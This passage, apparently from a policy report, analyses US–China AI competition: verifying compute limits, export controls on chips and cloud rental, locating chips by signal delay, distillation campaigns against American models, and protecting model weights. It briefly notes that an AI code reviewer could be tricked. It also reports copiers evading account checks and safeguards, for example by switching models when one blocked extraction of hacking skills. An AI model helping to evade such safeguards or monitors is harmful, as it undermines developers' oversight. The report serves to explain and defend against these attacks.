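For declared companies, Scher favours automated tools that read code and experiment logs and alert a human only when they find a possible violation. These would protect secrets better than human auditors who read everything. But the inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the AI doing the review.

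Checking the training methods used in large declared data centres is especially promising. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few unmonitored chips, but it would gain most by using it in a large training run. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. The secret research might still succeed, but its results would be much harder to exploit unless the group had a hidden data centre.

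Automated AI research would make secret projects harder to detect. At present a secret project needs chips and skilled people, who may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would need to know where the systems were running.

Scher is uncertain how easily governments could verify such restrictions, although MIRI, where Scher works, wants them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin quickly, while most methods for monitoring chips need further development. Scher warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive methods for surveillance and political repression.

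### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are discussing AI but are nowhere near an agreement on inspections. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments and revived interest in talks in the spring of 2026.

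During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

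An incident channel requires much less of a government than verification does, because each side decides what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explained that both countries would still first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

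Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The promise may be useful, but it concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues think verification is hardest. An observer could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

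It is unclear how much further Trump wants to go. He said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His administration also tightened limits on Chinese access to AI chips that week, which probably did not ease Beijing's suspicion that American proposals are meant to hold China back.

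In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that a binding agreement is probably impossible for now and that the two countries should pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would meet to compare risks and safety tests. American officials could not take Chinese assurances on trust, but a detailed conversation would show them whether their counterparts understood a danger and had worked on it. Sheehan thinks this would also make each side less likely to assume that the other was ignoring safety altogether.

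This approach avoids most of the problems of verification, because neither side has to admit inspectors or prove that it has no hidden data centres. But a method of testing for a dangerous ability can sometimes help a developer build it. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan also opposes trading Chinese safety measures for looser export controls, arguing that a government would carry out such measures half-heartedly.

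Sheehan's own account implies that parallel action would do little for a government that wants to limit its rival. Either country could speed up at any time without breaking a promise, and neither would have a right to inspect the other. But parallel action is easier to start than a treaty, and some national measures would make a treaty easier later. For example, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments track AI chips and keep AI data centres away from secret military sites, so that they could one day admit foreign inspectors without showing them anything else.

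## Limiting chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access

Export controls need the cooperation of a rival's suppliers but, unlike verification, don't need the rival's consent. Some of the things an AI developer needs most come from very few suppliers. The United States restricts what China can get from them at several points, from chipmaking machines to foreign data centres that rent out chips. It tightened these limits considerably in November 2026.

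### Where the supply chain narrows

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the disc with light, and other machines etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. Chinese foundries rely on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light and a film of water that sharpens the image. They can print patterns almost as fine by exposing a layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

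A packaging company then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging is enough to limit the output of finished chips, so a government can slow a rival without controlling all three.

| What a government withholds | Main suppliers | When the rival feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | ASML, Tokyo Electron, American toolmakers | After years, or sooner if servicing stops too |
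| Foundry services | TSMC, Samsung | Within months, as existing orders run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When its stockpile runs out |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and specialist firms | Within months, unless it can package chips at home |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD | At its next planned expansion |
| Cloud access | Data centre operators in many countries | As soon as the operator cuts it off |

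These timings are rough and depend mostly on what the rival already has. A Chinese factory can keep using the tools it has bought, although they need spare parts and maintenance. A ban on chip sales slows the growth of the rival's stock without reducing what it already has. If the rival would otherwise double its stock every year and the ban halves that growth rate, it will have 25 percent fewer chips after one year than it would have had, and 58 percent fewer after three years. Cutting off cloud access works fastest because it takes away chips that the rival is already using.

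### The rules in December 2026

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licensing rules also cover those companies' subsidiaries abroad (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The bureau is more lenient about the older H200, and since January it has considered licences for it case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). An independent American laboratory has to test the chips first, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States.

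Few H200s are now likely to reach China this way. Beijing has blocked imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the chip in China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The United States also claims authority over tools that other countries make. Under a rule of December 2024, a foreign tool can fall under American export law if it contains a single chip of American origin, and the bureau presumes that every tool does, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. But IFP considers immersion DUV machines the most important chokepoint in making AI chips, and no rule yet bars them from China as a whole. ASML and Tokyo Electron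 may also service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers may not do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Foundries have to treat certain chips made with advanced processes as data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed two ways of showing this when the designer comes from China or various other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such designers now generally need American approval. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company, but it also affects legitimate firms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers that do not yet have approval.

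The same rule extends the controls to rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

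12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

A limit of 750 H100s is low, because at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot was in talks to rent clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia processors in Europe, mainly to run its models. A cluster of that size would exceed the limit at least tenfold.

Sites that pool their computing count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Separate clusters below the threshold seem to remain legal, and a developer could still use them for small experiments or to serve customers. Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters must also find out who owns the data centre's customers.

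Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the local customer is, unless that customer belongs to an American company that files monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country would also require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

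Congress may soon write some of these limits into law. By December 4, the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None is law yet. As Eastland describes them:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
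- The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools and impose those controls on their companies if talks failed. Its authors dropped a complete ban on servicing restricted tools in China, so companies would need an American licence instead.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of tracking their location or monitoring the seller's inventory.

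The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the H200 rule largely alone, because Blackwell chips are a generation newer than the H200. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House of Representatives and would let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power directly. The November rule instead works through the chips in the data centre (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

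### How the American advantage shrinks

IFP estimates that the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and credits the controls on chipmaking tools for this lead. But it estimates that the United States can use only about ten times as much computing power as China. It attributes the smaller gap to four channels, most of which have narrowed since it published the estimate in August.

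| Channel | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved sales of chips such as the H200 | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 |
| Smuggling | Illegal, and the Chip Security Act would require tracking |
| Chips that foundries make for Chinese front companies | The November rule tightened the checks on designers |
| Rental of chips abroad | The November rule requires licences for large clusters |

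Renting matters much more than smuggling. Before the November rule, IFP had forecast that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Suppose that the United States stopped both completely and that Chinese companies could not replace what they lost. A tenfold American advantage would then grow to

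10 ÷ (1 − 0.33 − 0.07) ≈ 17 times.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, that amounts to three or four months of delay. It is also far below IFP's figure for production, partly because China has already bought many chips legally. IFP thinks the advantage could rise well above 100 times if the United States tightened its controls on both chips and tools, which would add several months to its lead.

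### The chips in Thailand

Kratsios made the best-known allegation of renting, which concerns Moonshot and the GB300s in Thailand. He wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used them to train its models, while IFP says the White House asserted that Moonshot used them to train K3 specifically. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Moonshot's later denial, which Stan reports, concerned the documents about servers in Qingyang and did not address Thailand.

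Kratsios called this a breach of export rules, but IFP wrote in August that Chinese companies could legally use such chips through the cloud. The disagreement comes from the wording of an October 2023 rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took that phrase to cover buying chips but not renting time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

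In November the bureau announced that the rule had always covered renting if a Chinese company was a data centre's only user or used more than half of its computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. Nvidia had reportedly told its data-centre customers to sell no more than 49 percent of their capacity to Chinese companies, just below that threshold.

Public accounts of the Thai chips do not specify how much of the data centre Moonshot used. If it was less than half, the arrangement may well have been legal at the time. If it was more, then under the bureau's reading, most of the blame would fall on whoever exported the chips or transferred them to the data centre. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, and an unlicensed purchase would be a much clearer violation.

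### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. He thought it happened far down the supply chain, through "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had complied with all US export laws. His testimony confirms that smuggling exists, but he didn't estimate how many chips had reached China, so it is little help in judging IFP's 7 percent figure.

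Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some of its inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. He also denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom he had had an affair and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

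Senators doubted much of this. Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Huang had previously claimed Nvidia tracked every chip. Teter had also contradicted Huang in closed testimony the day before, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). One of them, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's controls had probably suited a maker of video game chips, which is what the company started as.

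Chipmaking tools also reach restricted buyers, and penalties can take years. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, but by then the Chinese company could have been using the machines for about four years.

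### Finding a chip by signal delay

Chips could help to establish where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

0.010 s × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

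The chip is usually closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, because cables don't run straight and computers take time to respond. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without a faster connection. A radio link, for instance, carries signals at almost 300,000 kilometres a second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres. Anyone who extracted the secret key could also defeat the check by answering from a computer near the server.

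How much a reply proves depends on how far the server is from China. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or mainland China. Bangkok is only a little more than 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. If the reply took longer, a second server in another direction could narrow the area. A chip that does not reply could be anywhere, or broken, but its owner would have to explain the lack of a reply.

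The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The physics of signal delay is simple, so the harder problems are probably protecting the key and running enough servers. Nvidia had shared the industry's doubts, but three days before Huang testified, it said it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

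None of this would have stopped the alleged rental in Thailand, because a chip that a Chinese company uses remotely is still where its owner says it is. Location checks work against smuggling, but enforcing the cloud rule requires knowing who the customer is.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese developers are short of chips, as Moonshot's trouble serving K3 showed. Asianet Newsable reports that buyers wait up to six months for the large Chinese-made servers that can run such models. IFP attributes America's eight-month lead to its advantage in compute, and that advantage to the controls. But nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls, and a shortage gives them a strong reason to make their algorithms more efficient.

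Nvidia and AMD argue that tighter controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. In December 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told President Trump and Republican senators that restricting the company's sales would benefit only Chinese firms such as Huawei (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). He was more conciliatory at the 2026 hearing, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

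A former congressman makes a similar case in Townhall. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, so that China could not learn from American technology. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

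Huawei is growing, but chip counts are a poor measure of total computing power, and Epoch AI's memory estimates suggest that Nvidia still produces far more of it. The objection also assumes that Chinese chipmakers mainly lack customers. If they mainly lack tools and memory, a ban on Nvidia's chips gives them more orders than they can fill. The six-month waits suggest that supply is currently the tighter limit. If so, controls on tools slow the switch to Chinese chips that controls on chips encourage, and the two work much better together than chip controls would alone.

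Beijing's ban on H200 imports also weakens the case for selling more chips, because Nvidia is unlikely to keep Chinese developers dependent on products their own government blocks. American controls may have made Beijing more eager to become self-sufficient, but relaxing them did not reverse that policy.

Investors seem to expect the cloud rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the United States announced the rule, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's main foundry, rose by as much as 9 percent.

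The cost in lost sales varies by company. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October. As long as demand exceeds supply, it can sell most of the chips it withholds from China to other buyers. IFP argues that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American developers. ASML has more to lose because it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

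### Retaliation through minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China also restricted exports of seven rare earths, but that followed Trump's tariffs, so chip controls were not the only cause of the mineral dispute.

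The pressure seems to have worked. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, China suspended many of its mineral controls. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Business Times describes a wider, unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals.

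The November rule strained that bargain. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of stretching national security to suppress Chinese industry, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

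A week later, however, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but only until January 27, 2027. Beijing may have wanted to protect the trade talks or to keep the threat available for later. The truce runs out on January 10, so the United States could face a mineral cut-off while it is still deciding which data centres get licences.

### What CoCom achieved

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus, and each government enforced the lists at home. Soviet computers remained years behind Western ones, but central planning also held the industry back, so it is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

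CoCom's best-known failure involved companies from two of its member countries. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them. The public learned of the sales only in 1987, several years after the Soviet Union got the machines.

CoCom members also resisted when the United States imposed controls they had not agreed to. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration dropped the restrictions within five months.

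The MATCH Act would make a similar attempt. As introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to match American controls before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Washington has more leverage than it had in 1982, because advanced chipmaking tools come from a handful of companies and nearly all contain American chips. But the Dutch and Japanese governments have a strong reason to resist, because China is a far larger customer than the Soviet Union was. Their toolmakers would also have a reason to design out the American parts, as the satellite makers did.

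## Limiting the copying of models and methods

A rival short of chips can still copy much of the leader's work instead of repeating it. Some kinds of copying are much easier to restrict than others.

| Route | What the rival gains | What the leader can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Skills that took expensive training to develop | Screen customers, reveal less of the model's reasoning |
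| Theft of weights | The whole model | Secure the computers that hold it |
| Published research | Methods | Publish less |
| Open-weight models | A model to run, modify or learn from | Nothing after release |
| Hiring staff | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Retain people, prosecute theft of secrets |

Much of the talent was never under the leader's control. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

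Putting a product on the market also shows rivals that the idea behind it works. A source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce them. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

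loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ,

where n is the number of pieces of text in the teacher's answers and pᵢ is the probability that the student gave to piece i before seeing it. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the stronger model, or teacher, can already find correct solutions more often. Suppose a model solves a hard problem only once in 200 attempts. With reinforcement learning, it needs 200 attempts on average to produce one success to learn from. A teacher that solves the problem four times in five needs an average of 1.25 attempts to supply a correct solution. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American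 AI*, so a copier can avoid a large expense. The article also describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a teacher model can also write practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's own attempts. Grading is especially useful for long tasks, such as rewriting a large program, where only a capable model can judge whether the result works.

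A smaller student gains less because it has fewer parameters to store the teacher's knowledge and skills. It may learn to reproduce the style of an expert solution but fail on a new problem that requires the same method. Each extra answer from the teacher helps less than the last, and a small student stops improving sooner than a large one. IFP counts chip controls as a defence against distillation because a developer with few chips will struggle to train a large student.

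### The campaigns and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning to build R1, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had used outside routing services to get around its restrictions, Just Security reports. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name a culprit.

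Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added others in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
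| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they are a poor measure of how much the student models learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, passed off the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. Anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service then might have been testing Claude. Evaluators can avoid this by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

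Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request details that matched employees' public profiles, and reports from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, since 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

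Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, so these documents do not confirm the alleged fraud.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Several leading Chinese developers have since denied that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*). China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" and threatened countermeasures (Associated Press, 2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials said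 they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments.

The ministry also accused the United States of double standards. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that critics have long accused American developers of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can use it without a fake account.

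### Would stopping distillation add seven months?

IFP writes that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. It attributes the figure to "a US industry estimate" without naming the source or describing the method. American developers would benefit from stronger measures against distillation, so an estimate from one of them deserves some caution.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, an increase of up to six months. IFP believes the lag is eight months, and almost doubling that would add about seven, so the two estimates may differ mainly in their starting points. Anthropic forecasts that the United States will lead by 12 to 24 months, but only if it stops both distillation and evasion of chip controls.

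The seven-month estimate depends on how much copying the defences stop. Chinese developers can buy saved conversations from resellers, and Anthropic says SenseTime did so. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on Claude's outputs and released that model's weights, others can learn from it without using Anthropic's services.

The effect of limiting copying also depends on what Chinese developers do instead. They could pay experts to write training data, or spend more on reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying such data and training tasks is relatively undeveloped, which suggests that losing access to the models they copy would hurt developers at first. That industry could grow, however.

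Finally, an estimate like this needs a date, because the lead would grow gradually. If Chinese developers would advance at two-thirds of the American pace without copying, they would fall four months further behind each year, and it would take 21 months to add seven months to the lead.

Nobody has directly measured how much distillation improves a model. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, once with the copied data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress.

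The next Chinese models may provide better evidence, because American developers have recently made copying much harder. However, the new restrictions on renting chips took effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown. A gain of a few months seems plausible. Seven months is possible, but the public evidence is too weak for a government to plan around that figure.

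### Detecting copiers and checking customers

Counting each account's requests would miss many copiers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged fewer than six a day per account, well within normal use.

Developers look for signs of copying across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised activity and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Resellers make this harder by mixing a copier's requests with those of ordinary customers. Cloud companies can also hide copying unintentionally. Amazon, for example, promises its customers not to share their prompts and answers with the developers whose models it hosts.

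Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it now asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. It also shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the original. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has begun to charge for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. According to the same article, Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

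The exchanges that remain after such a large reduction may still be useful. If the measures had removed 90 percent of the 190 million exchanges, 19 million would have remained, more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99 percent reduction would have left 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples that improved DeepSeek's small model. A large student model needs far more data, so the reduction could matter a great deal for frontier models. Anthropic has said that the measures may not work for long.

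Stronger protection at one company can also lead copiers to target another. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Z.ai switched to another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

### Sharing warnings and punishing copiers

By sharing warnings, companies could spot a campaign that looks innocent to each of them separately. CNAS proposes a common database of hashes of suspicious prompts. Matching hashes at two companies could reveal a campaign without either company disclosing its customers' text. The hashes would need to match for similar prompts, not only identical ones. CNAS suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already helps its members share information.

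American companies worry that sharing information about distillation could break antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of customers' communications. In 2014 the US government said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity data should not raise antitrust concerns, and CNAS and IFP want similar guidance for distillation.

IFP also wants Congress to pass the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a safe harbour, or protection from antitrust claims. As drafted, the act would give companies a defence they could probably use only after a long and expensive exchange of documents. IFP wants courts to dismiss covered claims promptly instead. The protection could stay narrow, since companies can warn each other about fraudulent accounts without discussing prices or release plans.

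Punishing a foreign company for copying a model is harder. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department does not treat a model's answers as controlled exports, so even putting a company on the Entity List might not bar American developers from letting their models answer its questions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill in April that would authorise sanctions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese developers. Toner adds that some measures could hurt American companies' sales or divert resources from worse threats, and favours steps that also help against those threats.

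### Protecting the weights

Theft of a model's weights is one of the more serious threats, because the thief gets the whole model at once. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels, each based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders |
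| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to IFP, AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed attackers from stealing weights. IFP wants the government to build a data centre at security level 4 or 5, and cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small prototype and $277–345 million for a full version. These sums are small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on AI, but they cover only one facility. Protecting every data centre that serves a popular model would cost much more, and strict security would probably slow researchers down.

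One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The slower rate gives guards more time to notice a theft, but it does not stop an employee who can remove a storage drive.

A stolen model needs chips to run and becomes outdated as the leader improves its own. A model that could do AI research by itself would be an exception, because the thief could use it to develop better ones. Security for model weights should therefore improve before developers fully automate their research.

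### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy slows copying, but outsiders also use papers, models' visible reasoning and released models to judge a developer's progress. A government that encourages its companies to hide all of these may find it harder to assess the companies' risks or convince a rival that they are keeping to a limit.

The leader can also learn what its rival is doing from what the rival copies. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Z.ai's interest in hacking was similarly a clue to what GLM-5.3 would be good at. If these companies switch to buying transcripts or using their own methods, Anthropic will see less of what they are doing.

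China may become more secretive too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did restrict it, American evaluators could no longer download those models to test them.

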